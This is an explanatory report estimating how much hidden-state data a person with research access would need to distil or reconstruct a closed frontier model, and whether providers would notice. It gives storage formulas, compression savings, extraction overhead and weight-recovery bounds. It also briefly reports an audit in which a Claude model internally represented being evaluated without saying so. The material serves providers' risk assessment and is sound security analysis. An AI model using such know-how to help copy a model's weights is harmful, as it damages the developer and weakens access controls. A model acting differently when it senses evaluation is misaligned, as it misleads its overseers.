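# How much data activation-level distillation of a frontier model would need, and whether a provider would notice

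## Hidden states, distillation and outside access to model internals

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It can also work on someone else's model, which concerns companies that sell access to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) but keep private its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

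Most distillation uses only the teacher model's outputs, either its text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Activation-level distillation also uses the teacher's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while producing its answer. Researchers who study how models work have legitimate reasons to want the same data. A provider that shares activations therefore needs to know how many someone would need to copy the model, how much data they would have to transfer, and whether that transfer would look different from research.

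### One token through a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. Before a transformer can process text, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each its index in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then turns the index into a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The vector passes through a stack of L layers, where L is the depth. Each layer computes an update from the token's current vector and from the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the update to what was already there:

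hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + uₖ₊₁

Here hₖ is the token's vector after layer k, and uₖ₊₁ is the update from the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the model draws its next token from them.

A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector hₖ of d numbers that the model computes for one token after a given layer. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) used a teacher model with 34 layers and a width of 2,560. For each token, the teacher produces 34 hidden states of 2,560 numbers each and computes 32,000 logits from the last one.

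Hidden states can hold information that never reaches the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of models trained at Anthropic to translate hidden states into plain descriptions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model's hidden states represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. Findings like this are why safety researchers ask for hidden states, and they also suggest why an imitator might want them.

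### Training a student on outputs and on hidden states

Output distillation comes in two forms. With the teacher's text alone, the student trains as any language model does: its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from the whole distribution. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.2, the text shows one of the two words and the probabilities show both. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's distribution p and the student's distribution q, summed over every token x in the vocabulary:

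KL(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

The KL term is zero when the two distributions match. In Guigon and colleagues' version, the full loss is (1 − α) times the ordinary text loss plus α · τ² times the KL term. The weight α sets the balance between the two. The temperature τ divides the logits before softmax, and a value above one flattens the distribution so that unlikely tokens count for more.

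Activation-level distillation adds a term for the hidden states. Let a be the teacher's hidden state at some layer and b the student's at a comparable depth. The two usually differ in length (the students in these experiments had widths of 640 and 1,152), so a learned matrix W first projects b up to the teacher's width. The loss is the mean squared error between the two after scaling each to length one:

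MSE( a / ‖a‖ , Wb / ‖Wb‖ )

W is trained alongside the student and is not needed once training ends. The scaling matters because each layer adds to the vector, so deeper models can build up larger values. The mean squared size of the teacher's middle-layer states was about 300,000, compared with about 100,000 in a smaller model of the same family. A student with few layers cannot easily reach the teacher's scale.

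A trainer can minimise all the loss terms together or work in two phases. Romero and colleagues introduced the two-phase method for image networks in their 2015 paper FitNets. The first phase trains only the student's layers up to a chosen point, so that their output matches the teacher's middle layer. The second phase is ordinary output distillation.

Neither schedule needs much extra computation once the teacher's states are stored. For the smaller student, Guigon and colleagues put the extra computation for the joint method at under 3 per cent per token. Storage is harder because trainers must keep each hidden state vector whole, whereas they commonly keep only the 128 highest of some 256,000 logits with little loss. The experiments therefore used a single layer of the teacher. The benefit was slightly better text prediction, with no consistent advantage on other tests.

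### Four levels of access

What an imitator can attempt depends on what the provider returns. The labels in the third column come from the literature on AI auditing.

| Access | What the provider returns | Usual label | Distillation it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The teacher's answer, sometimes with its written reasoning | Black-box | Output distillation on text |
| Top logits | Scores or log-probabilities for the likeliest next tokens at each position | Grey-box | Output distillation with a KL loss over those tokens |
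| Hidden states | A vector of d numbers per token for each layer requested | Grey-box for reading alone; white-box with power to alter them | Activation-level distillation |
| Code run on the provider's machines | Whatever results of the researcher's program the provider releases | De facto white-box | Depends on what the provider releases |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the boundary between grey-box and white-box access used here. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access "de facto white-box" when outsiders can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

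The bottom row differs in kind from the row above it because of what leaves the provider's machines. A researcher whose code runs beside the model might compute on a billion hidden states and export a single number, while a researcher with the third kind of access exports the vectors. For theft, only the exported data matters.

Charnock and colleagues warn that even at the second level, an evaluator could infer a model's width, d, from its log-probabilities. Every set of logits is computed from only d numbers through one fixed matrix, so a large enough collection reveals d. With activations and gradients (the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight), they add, an evaluator might recover the embedding layer or even weights. That would be reconstruction of the teacher's own parameters, whereas distillation aims only for a student that behaves like the teacher.

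Engineering difficulty probably isn't what stops providers from exposing hidden states. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that the widely used Hugging Face software already returns hidden states for models whose weights the user has. Faster serving systems offer less access, but the tool that Yu and colleagues built for them captures internal states while slowing batch processing by 0.4 to 6.8 per cent. Operators can also use such a tool themselves, for example to run probes, which are small classifiers that read hidden states and flag risky conversations.

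### The case for wider access, and what followed

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that outside auditors of proprietary models had too little access. The publicly known audits had involved queries and a limited set of documents. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and query-only (black-box) tests had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, because its explanations tend not to reflect its actual reasoning.

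The paper illustrates what hidden states would add with the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor with black-box access can look for pandering in conversations, while one with hidden states can train a classifier to tell from them whether the user has professed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander on that point. This is stronger evidence than any number of transcripts, although the paper acknowledges that such methods are imperfect.

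Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal security safeguards. Auditors would run white-box tools through an interface without receiving the weights, work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, and follow confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. The group thought that auditors would then pose about as much risk as existing practices do, and perhaps less than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire. The interface is the weakest of the three safeguards. Casper and colleagues noted that withholding weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction, since some combinations of weights and activations could reveal the parameters, and they called the design of a secure and flexible interface an open problem.

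Policy on outside access changed before practice did. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which it does not define, and treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to fill the gap and placed white-box access in the top one, under the code's heading of "more innovative" processes. They also recorded that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also urged developers and governments to adopt shared tiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations.

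### Who has internal access today

Government institutes work with AI companies by consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes, and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports the British institute's ongoing voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its newest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The institute had tested an earlier version in April with a simulated 32-step network attack, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Such a test examines the model's behaviour and doesn't require access to its hidden states. In the United States,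 a 2026 executive order envisages a voluntary preview for the government before any other partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

Independent evaluators have gained more access, most of it since September 2026. As late as June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and only through an interface. It had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning). This is generous black-box access in the taxonomy of Charnock and colleagues.

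Anthropic then began to bring outside evaluators into the company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it promised access comparable to an employee's and acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see. A month later, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in set categories, including details of model architecture. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most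 of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers.

OpenAI's pilot is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than that. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support this description. OpenAI-approved staff get six weeks on site, using OpenAI's devices, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Six people from Apollo Research have four months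 under what its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".

Goodfire comes closest to the access at issue here. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse model internals with Goodfire's own platform. Their findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to reach hidden states through the internal tools, but the terms reported above leave this unclear. None of those terms provides for taking hidden states off the company's machines. They also do not cover fellows, the outside researchers whom some laboratories fund for a limited period, who would be another natural group to request hidden states.

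### The assumed thief

The estimates below assume that the thief is a person or group with research access to a closed model's hidden states but not its weights. The thief chooses the input text and receives the model's outputs and its hidden states at one or more layers. The estimates don't cover an intruder who copies the weights and so has no need to distil the model, or an ordinary customer who collects answers through a text interface, as known distillation campaigns have done.

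Judging by published discussions of this risk, nobody has reported such a theft from a closed frontier model. Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues both treat leaks through internal access as possible, though Charnock and colleagues call them unlikely. Neither group names a case when discussing such leaks. This is weak reassurance, because few outsiders have had the access the theft would require, and a theft that nobody noticed would leave no public record.

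The scale of the task for a thief with this access depends on the token budget T (the number of tokens for which the thief obtains hidden states) and on the amount of data per token.

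## How many bytes of hidden states one token produces

The amount of data per token depends on how many layers the thief captures, on the model's width d, and on how many bytes each number takes up:

bytes per token = (layers captured) × d × (bytes per number)

Models commonly store their hidden states in bfloat16, which takes two bytes per number. Capturing a hidden state of width d from each of L layers therefore produces 2 × L × d bytes per token. This leaves out the embedding vector that enters the first layer, because it depends only on the token's identity.

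Disk use in a large interpretability project agrees with the formula. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) needed about 100 TiB (tebibytes, about 1.1 trillion bytes each) to store activations for 8 billion tokens from one point in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, at four bytes per number. The model's width is 3,584, so the formula gives 104 TiB.

### Open models as stand-ins

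Most commercial providers do not publish the width or depth of their models, and outsiders can estimate them only roughly. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an estimation method on 32 open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. Their estimates were off by 23 per cent on average for width, and by about 53 per cent for depth in the larger models. If both errors were in the same direction, the estimated bytes per token could be from about a third of the true figure to almost double it.

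This section therefore uses open models with published shapes in place of closed ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the Llama figures below, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the DeepSeek figures. The byte counts are calculated from those shapes at 16 bits per number, with 1 KB equal to 1,000 bytes. A provider can put its own model's numbers into the formula.

| Model | Width (d) | Layers (L) | One layer | All layers |
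|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 8.2 KB | 262 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 61 | 14.3 KB | 874 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 32.8 KB | 4.13 MB |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to these totals. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and the larger Llama model has 405 billion, yet DeepSeek-V3 produces only about a fifth as many bytes per token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers hold many sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Extra experts add parameters without lengthening the vector that passes from layer to layer. The Llama models are dense, so every token uses all their parameters.

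Several of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. If closed frontier models are too, the DeepSeek shape is probably a better guide to them than the 405B shape. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, but its width is also 7,168, according to PyTorch's *TorchSpec*, which describes software for training small models on the hidden states of large ones. A closed model could still be wider or deeper, so the 405B shape is useful as a high case.

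The formula also assumes that a single vector per token passes between layers, but DeepSeek's next generation departs from this design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes strengthening the usual residual connections (the additions that carry a token's vector from one layer to the next) with "hyper-connections". These generally carry several vectors per token, so a full capture could be several times larger than 2 × L × d.

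### Text and logits by comparison

Text takes up far less space than hidden states. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, or about four bytes of plain text. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which describes interpretability tools trained on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, counts two bytes per token for text and about 8,000 for one layer's hidden state, a 4,096-fold increase. But two bytes can represent only 65,536 vocabulary entries and this model has 128,256, so two bytes are too few to identify every token. At four bytes per token, the ratio is 2,048 for one layer and about 66,000 for all 32.

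Logits are also small if the provider or the trainer keeps only the highest ones. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts six bytes per logit, four for the token's index in the vocabulary and two for the logit's value. 128 logits then take 768 bytes, less than a tenth of a single hidden state from the 8B model. The full set of 128,256 logits would take 257 KB at two bytes each, nearly as much as the hidden states of all 32 layers.

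Researchers disagree about how much a student loses when it sees only the top logits. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), a student trained on 100 stored logits per token had almost the same training loss as one that learned from the live teacher. Khanbayov and Kurban reply that similar training loss does not establish similar quality. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B into a 1B student. The student's perplexity on new text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 12.150 with 256 logits per token and 11.653 with the teacher's full distribution.

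The last hidden state can replace the full distribution, because multiplying it by the model's output matrix gives every logit exactly. The state takes 8,192 bytes, compared with 257 KB for the distribution. A student trained on these stored states reached a perplexity of 11.656, practically the same as a student trained on the live teacher. However, the method requires the output matrix, which is part of the weights that the assumed thief does not have.

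The last hidden state took no more storage than 1,024 logits, and it gave better results than the logits for three of five teacher models and worse results for the other two.

### Other places to capture within a layer

The figures so far count one vector per layer, but researchers often want more. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. He and colleagues trained separate tools on the output of each part and on the hidden state.

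Attention works with three vectors per token, called the query, the key and the value. In Llama 3.1 8B the query has 4,096 numbers. The key and the value have 1,024 each, because the model's 32 attention heads share eight sets of them. The feed-forward part projects the token twice into a space of 14,336 numbers, and the output of each part again has 4,096. Capturing all of this gives, for each layer:

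4,096 + (2 × 1,024) + (2 × 14,336) + (2 × 4,096) = 43,008 numbers

That is 10.5 times the hidden state alone. Over 32 layers at 16 bits, it raises the total from 262 KB to 2.75 MB per token.

Attention patterns can be larger still. They record how strongly each head weights each token in the context, so their size grows with the length of the text. At position 4,096, a token has 32 heads × 4,096 tokens = 131,072 attention weights in every layer, 32 times the size of its hidden state. The fast attention software that most providers use never writes these weights to memory, so recording them requires slower code.

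The activation-matching loss described earlier needs only hidden states, and the estimates for theft therefore use the smaller figures in the table.

### What extraction costs the provider

A model computes its hidden states whether or not anyone saves them. Saving them adds the work of copying them from GPU memory, which the software soon reuses, to the host computer's main memory.

Yu and colleagues' tool, DMI-Lib, does this without pausing the model for each transfer. At every capture point, a small operation copies the vector into a reserved buffer on the GPU. A separate thread on the host computer checks for finished copies and moves them in batches over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the host. Other threads then match each vector to its request and tokens and write it to memory or a database.

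Capturing one hidden state per layer plus the final outputs with DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 1.0 to 3.3 per cent. The range of 0.4 to 6.8 per cent quoted earlier comes from a heavier test with seven capture points per layer. In the same test, the standard hooks in the machine-learning library PyTorch slowed processing by 34 to 60 per cent because they interrupt the model at each capture point. In live serving, DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6 per cent. In a separate trial, writing the data to a database on disk added about 5 per cent to the running time.

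The overhead stays low only while the link can carry captured data as fast as the model produces it. A model produces hidden states fastest during prefill, when it reads all the tokens of a prompt at once. In a test with prefill only, a small set of capture points added 12.9 to 31.6 per cent overhead. When Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 points, including attention patterns, the overhead rose to between 575 and 726 per cent. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Discarding the captures from some requests cut the overhead from 692 to 56 per cent but left the captured data incomplete.

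If the link carries 50 GB per second, a round figure for a current server GPU, it can transfer hidden states for about 190,000 tokens per second at 262 KB per token. That is far more than one GPU is likely to process with an 8B model. At 2.75 MB per token, the link can handle about 18,000 tokens per second, which a GPU processing prompts may well exceed.

The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over exactly to a frontier model. The overhead should be proportionally smaller for a frontier model, because wider models do more computation per byte of hidden state. Based on the table's figures, Llama 3.1 8B produces about 33 KB of hidden states per token for every billion parameters it uses, compared with about 24 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, and about 10 KB for Llama 3.1 405B.

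All of these measurements are limited to the provider's own memory and disks, so they do not include the resources needed to send the data to anyone outside.

### How far hidden states can shrink

The simplest way for a thief, or a researcher with a limited connection, to reduce the data might be to use fewer bits per number. Going from 32 bits to 16 has almost no effect on results. Lieberum and colleagues saw a negligible difference when they ran both Gemma 2 and their interpretability tools in bfloat16. Khanbayov and Kurban found that the distillation loss was identical at each of 200 training steps whether they used stored 16-bit states or the live teacher. The figures in the table are already based on 16-bit numbers.

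Storing each number in eight bits would halve the size of the hidden states again. In Khanbayov and Kurban's scheme, each number becomes a whole number between −127 and 127, and the vector carries one four-byte scale factor. A hidden state from Llama 3.1 8B then takes 4,100 bytes. The reconstruction error on a real model was small, at 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, but nearly seven orders of magnitude larger than on an artificial one. The paper does not report training a student on the 8-bit states, and it tested only the last hidden state. The error might be larger in middle layers if a few of their numbers are much larger than the rest, because a single scale factor would then leave little precision for the small ones.

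Capturing fewer layers saves much more. Guigon and colleagues used one teacher layer in the experiments described earlier, so their slight gains in text prediction needed only 1/34 of the data in a full capture. PyTorch describes a commercial use that captures four layers. The software trains "draft" models, which guess a large model's next few tokens to speed it up, on three intermediate hidden states and the last one. A sample of 131,072 tokens from Kimi K2.5 produced about 7 GB of hidden states and 1 MB of token indices. The formula gives the same result for the hidden states, at 57 KB per token.

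Neither source compares accuracy across different numbers of layers, so we don't know how much benefit a thief would give up by taking one layer instead of sixty. A student can match, one to one, at most as many teacher layers as it has layers of its own. The smallest student that Yu and colleagues trained in a distillation trial had nine layers, while the teacher had 36.

A third possibility is low-rank projection, which replaces the d numbers with a smaller set of weighted sums. Khanbayov and Kurban did not test this directly, but their results on logits give some idea of how much information it would lose. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, and k log-probabilities provide k − 1 such sums, because softmax removes the logits' overall level. With Llama 3.1 8B, they rebuilt the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly from 0.9 × d logits (a KL divergence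 of about 0.0001). With Qwen3-1.7B, which has a width of 2,048, keeping only 256 logits left a divergence of 0.485, roughly what remained after training a 0.6B student to imitate the same model. This is weak evidence against low-rank projection, because a projection fitted to the hidden states might lose less.

Sparse autoencoders can compress a single vector much further. These are small networks that learn to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The autoencoders that He and colleagues trained use about 50 entries per token, so at six bytes per entry the description takes 300 bytes, 27 times less than the original. It preserves much of the content, but not all of it. When the researchers replaced the hidden states in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with reconstructions from a dictionary of about 128,000 entries, the model's prediction loss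 rose by 0.162, which corresponds to an 18 per cent increase in perplexity. In the version tuned to follow instructions, the loss rose by 0.090. A thief would also need an autoencoder that fits the closed model, and training one takes a large number of that model's hidden states.

The table below applies the better-supported savings to DeepSeek-V3's shape. All the sizes are calculations.

| Capture | Bytes per token | Reduction | Evidence on accuracy |
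|---|---|---|---|
| 61 layers, 16 bits | 874 KB | None | No loss from storage where the teacher computes at 16 bits |
| 61 layers, 8 bits | 437 KB | 2 times | Small reconstruction error, last hidden state only |
| 4 layers, 16 bits | 57 KB | 15 times | In use for draft models; no comparison with more layers |
| 1 layer, 16 bits | 14.3 KB | 61 times | Slight gain in text prediction over output distillation |
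| 1 layer, 8 bits | 7.2 KB | 122 times | No test of the two savings together |

For a model of this shape, a defensible estimate is therefore that storage can be reduced by a factor of about 2 to 120. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the choice of layers, since the evidence supports shrinking each vector by only a factor of two. The range excludes projection and sparse autoencoders, whose drawbacks are either poorly measured or clearly larger. Even at 7.2 KB, a token's hidden state would be about nine times the size of 128 stored logits.

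## The fewest tokens that could determine the teacher's weights

A thief who worked out the teacher's weights exactly would not need to train a student. Solving for the weights requires at least as many equations as there are unknown weights, which gives a lower bound on the number of tokens needed. Real recovery would take more tokens, possibly far more. The bound does not apply to distillation, because a useful student need not have the same weights as the teacher.

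### Counting unknowns and equations

If the thief has every token's hidden state before and after every layer, they can fit each layer's weights as a separate regression from its inputs to its outputs. Mistakes in one layer do not spread to the next, because the thief always works from the teacher's own states.

In the standard design, the attention part of a layer has four d × d matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output. The feed-forward part expands the vector to 4d numbers and shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 4d² weights each. The unknowns in one layer are therefore:

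4d² + 8d² = 12d²

Llama 3.1 405B has smaller key and value matrices and a third feed-forward matrix, but these differences hardly change the total. With d = 16,384 and 126 layers, the formula gives 405.9 billion weights.

Each token supplies d equations, one for each number in the layer's output. The token budget must therefore satisfy:

T ≥ 12d² / d = 12d

For d = 16,384, this is 196,608 tokens, about the length of one long novel. The same tokens can be used for all 126 layers, since each token passes through every layer.

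At 12d tokens, the exported hidden states take up as much space as the model. They contain 12d tokens × L layers × d numbers, or 12d²L numbers, and the layers contain 12d²L weights. At 16 bits per number, both come to 812 GB. Copying the hidden states for T tokens moves T / 12d times as much data as copying the weights, so a million tokens from every layer would take up about five times as much space as the model. If the provider stores weights in 8 bits and exports states in 16, the two sizes are equal at 6d tokens.

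Hidden states are therefore an inefficient way to take a model's weights, even if the algebra works perfectly. The assumed thief would use them only because he or she cannot access the weights directly.

Capturing more points inside each layer reduces the number of tokens needed, but not the number of bytes. Llama 3.1 8B has about 53,000 × d weights per layer, so hidden states alone require at least 53,000 tokens, or 14 GB. If the thief also had the vectors inside each layer, they could solve for each matrix with a separate regression. The widest matrix takes 14,336 inputs, so about 14,000 tokens could be enough. But each token would then produce 2.75 MB, raising the total to 39 GB.

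Text carries far less information per token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits, so it would take at least 380 billion tokens of text to match the number of bits in the larger Llama model's weights, at 16 bits per weight.

### The count for a mixture-of-experts model

Each expert layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts, and each expert has three matrices of 2,048 × d weights. A token still supplies d equations, so d cancels out:

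T ≥ 256 × 3 × 2,048 = 1,572,864

Attention and the shared expert, which processes every token, add about 2 per cent. The minimum is about 1.6 million tokens, eight times the figure for the 405B model, although DeepSeek-V3's hidden states are less than half as wide. Here too, the hidden states take up roughly as much storage as the weights. At 874 KB per token, the states total 1.4 TB, and the 671 billion weights take 1.3 TB at 16 bits.

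This count wrongly assumes that every equation helps determine every expert. The layer's router, which assigns tokens to experts, activates only 8 of the 256 for each token (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025), so a token gives no information about the other 248. One expert has 6,144 × d unknowns, so at least 6,144 tokens must pass through it, even if the thief already knows everything else in the layer. If all experts were used equally, each would receive about 49,000 of the 1.6 million tokens. An expert that handles less than an eighth of that average would get too few. If the router chose an expert for only one token in 10,000, the thief would need at least 61 million tokens.

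How unevenly the experts are used depends on the text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a correction that makes overloaded experts less likely to be chosen and underloaded ones more likely, based on the load across each training batch. On text that resembles the training data, few experts should be very rarely used. But an expert can still specialise in one language or one kind of code while the batch as a whole stays balanced, and a thief whose text lacks that material would seldom activate it.

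### A case where the minimum is enough

For a purely linear layer, the smallest possible number of tokens does recover the weights exactly. Take d = 3 and a secret matrix W with these rows:

(2, 0, 1)
(1, −1, 0)
(0, 3, 1)

W has nine unknowns, and each input–output pair gives three equations, so three pairs could be enough. Suppose the thief sees these:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
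| (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 3) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 4) |

The first output is the first column of W. Subtracting the first output from the second gives the second column, (0, −1, 3), and subtracting the second from the third gives the third column, (1, 0, 1). In general, if X holds d inputs as columns and Y holds their outputs, then W = YX⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the inputs are linearly independent. If the third input were (2, 1, 0), the sum of the first two, its output would be the sum of their outputs. The thief would have nine equations, but three would follow from the other six, and the third column of W could be anything.

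### Why a real layer needs more

Hidden states in a real model are never quite so redundant, but they are strongly correlated. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) found that the final hidden states of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, have 768 dimensions but effectively vary in only 757 directions. Along the other 11, the states provide almost no information about the weights.

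Inputs that vary only slightly are nearly as bad as inputs that don't vary at all, because the outputs are rounded. Suppose the third input in the example were (1, 1, 0.01). The true output is (2.01, 0, 3.01), but bfloat16 has steps of 1/64 between 2 and 4, so the thief sees about (2.016, 0, 3.016). Subtracting the second output and dividing by 0.01 gives (1.56, 0, 1.56) for the third column instead of (1, 0, 1). Transformers add a further difficulty because each layer adds its update, the part that depends on its weights, to a larger vector. Rounding can change each number in the sum by up to 0.4 per cent. If the update is a twentieth of the total, the error can reach 8 per cent of the update. More tokens help to average out such errors.

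A layer applies nonlinear functions between its matrices, so having enough equations no longer guarantees a single solution or a practical way to find one. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) studies simple feed-forward networks in which every layer's output is visible and the nonlinear function never gives two inputs the same output. The observer can therefore undo the function and solve for each matrix as in the example. For almost all weights, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough, and the paper gives networks for which one fewer input is not enough.

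This result does not apply to transformers. The SiLU function in Llama's feed-forward layers dips below zero before it rises, so two inputs can give the same output, and the thief does not see the vectors that enter and leave it. Sarangi and colleagues also prove a more general result for smooth networks with visible layers. It is always enough to have as many inputs as the network has parameters, plus the number of parameters in its largest layer, plus one. If this applied to the 405B shape, it would give about 409 billion inputs, some two million times the minimum from counting. That figure is a guarantee for every possible setting of the weights at once, so a typical model might need far fewer. The theory therefore settles little for a model of this size. The theorem also does not cover mixture-of-experts layers, whose output jumps when the router switches experts.

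Because attention draws on earlier tokens, the thief also needs complete passages. The first token of a passage can attend only to itself, so the query and key matrices don't affect it and it gives no equations for them. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to give an exact method for recovering a single attention head that returns one number. Inputs of length one show how the head uses a token's content, and inputs of length two then show how it weighs tokens against each other. The procedure takes on the order of d² queries.

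That method relies on choosing the input vectors freely. Here the thief can choose only text, which the earlier layers turn into the vectors that reach a deep layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe learning from random examples as much harder than from chosen queries. They also show that when several heads contribute to one output, different weights can produce identical results. *Finite Probes Suffice* gets further by assuming that the output of every layer is visible. For a stack of attention layers with width d and h heads, d(2h + 1) + 1 suitably designed inputs are then enough for almost all weights. At the width and head count of Llama 3.1 8B, this is about 266,000 inputs of up to 129 tokens each. The proof leaves out feed-forward parts and normalisation, which every current language model has.

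Finally, no text exercises everything a model can do. Sarangi and colleagues prove an extreme case of this for networks built on the ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. For any finite list of inputs, there are two different networks, each with three hidden neurons, that produce the same outputs on the whole list. The output of one can have a narrow spike between two of the inputs where the other has none. A large model could likewise respond to a rare phrase in a way that never appears in the thief's data.

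The count would be lower if the teacher's matrices had low rank, meaning that each is the product of two much thinner ones and so has fewer unknowns. For a single head of rank r, Bhattamishra and colleagues need on the order of rd queries instead of d². The count would also be lower if the thief knew that the teacher was a modified version of an open model, because only the changes would be unknown. Neither seems likely to help much with a frontier model that its developer trained from scratch.

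### What researchers have recovered from outputs

Published attacks have fully recovered only small networks. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020), the attacker sees only the final output of a ReLU network. Such a network is linear except where a neuron switches between zero and a positive value. The attacker finds those points and measures how the slope changes there to learn each neuron's weights. After recovering a layer, the attacker removes it and repeats the process on the next.

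The attack recovered a handwritten-digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The largest error in any weight was about one billionth. Each query returned one number, so counting one number per parameter gives a minimum of about 100,000 queries, and the attack used 30 times as many. A deeper network with 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries, or 92 times its minimum. These ratios come from output-only attacks on tiny networks and do not transfer to hidden states, but they illustrate how far above the minimum a working method can be.

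The 2020 attack assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input and received outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Later attacks worked on larger networks and dropped some of these assumptions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) applied an improved attack to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) needed only the predicted label, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) did not require prior knowledge of the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) reviews other work that applied the layer-by-layer approach to convolutional networks, a common design for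 images.

An attacker who sees only outputs must also work out which layer each signal comes from. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes how a neuron in a deeper layer can look like one in the target layer, with apparent weights that mix all the active paths leading to it. Access to hidden states would remove this problem.

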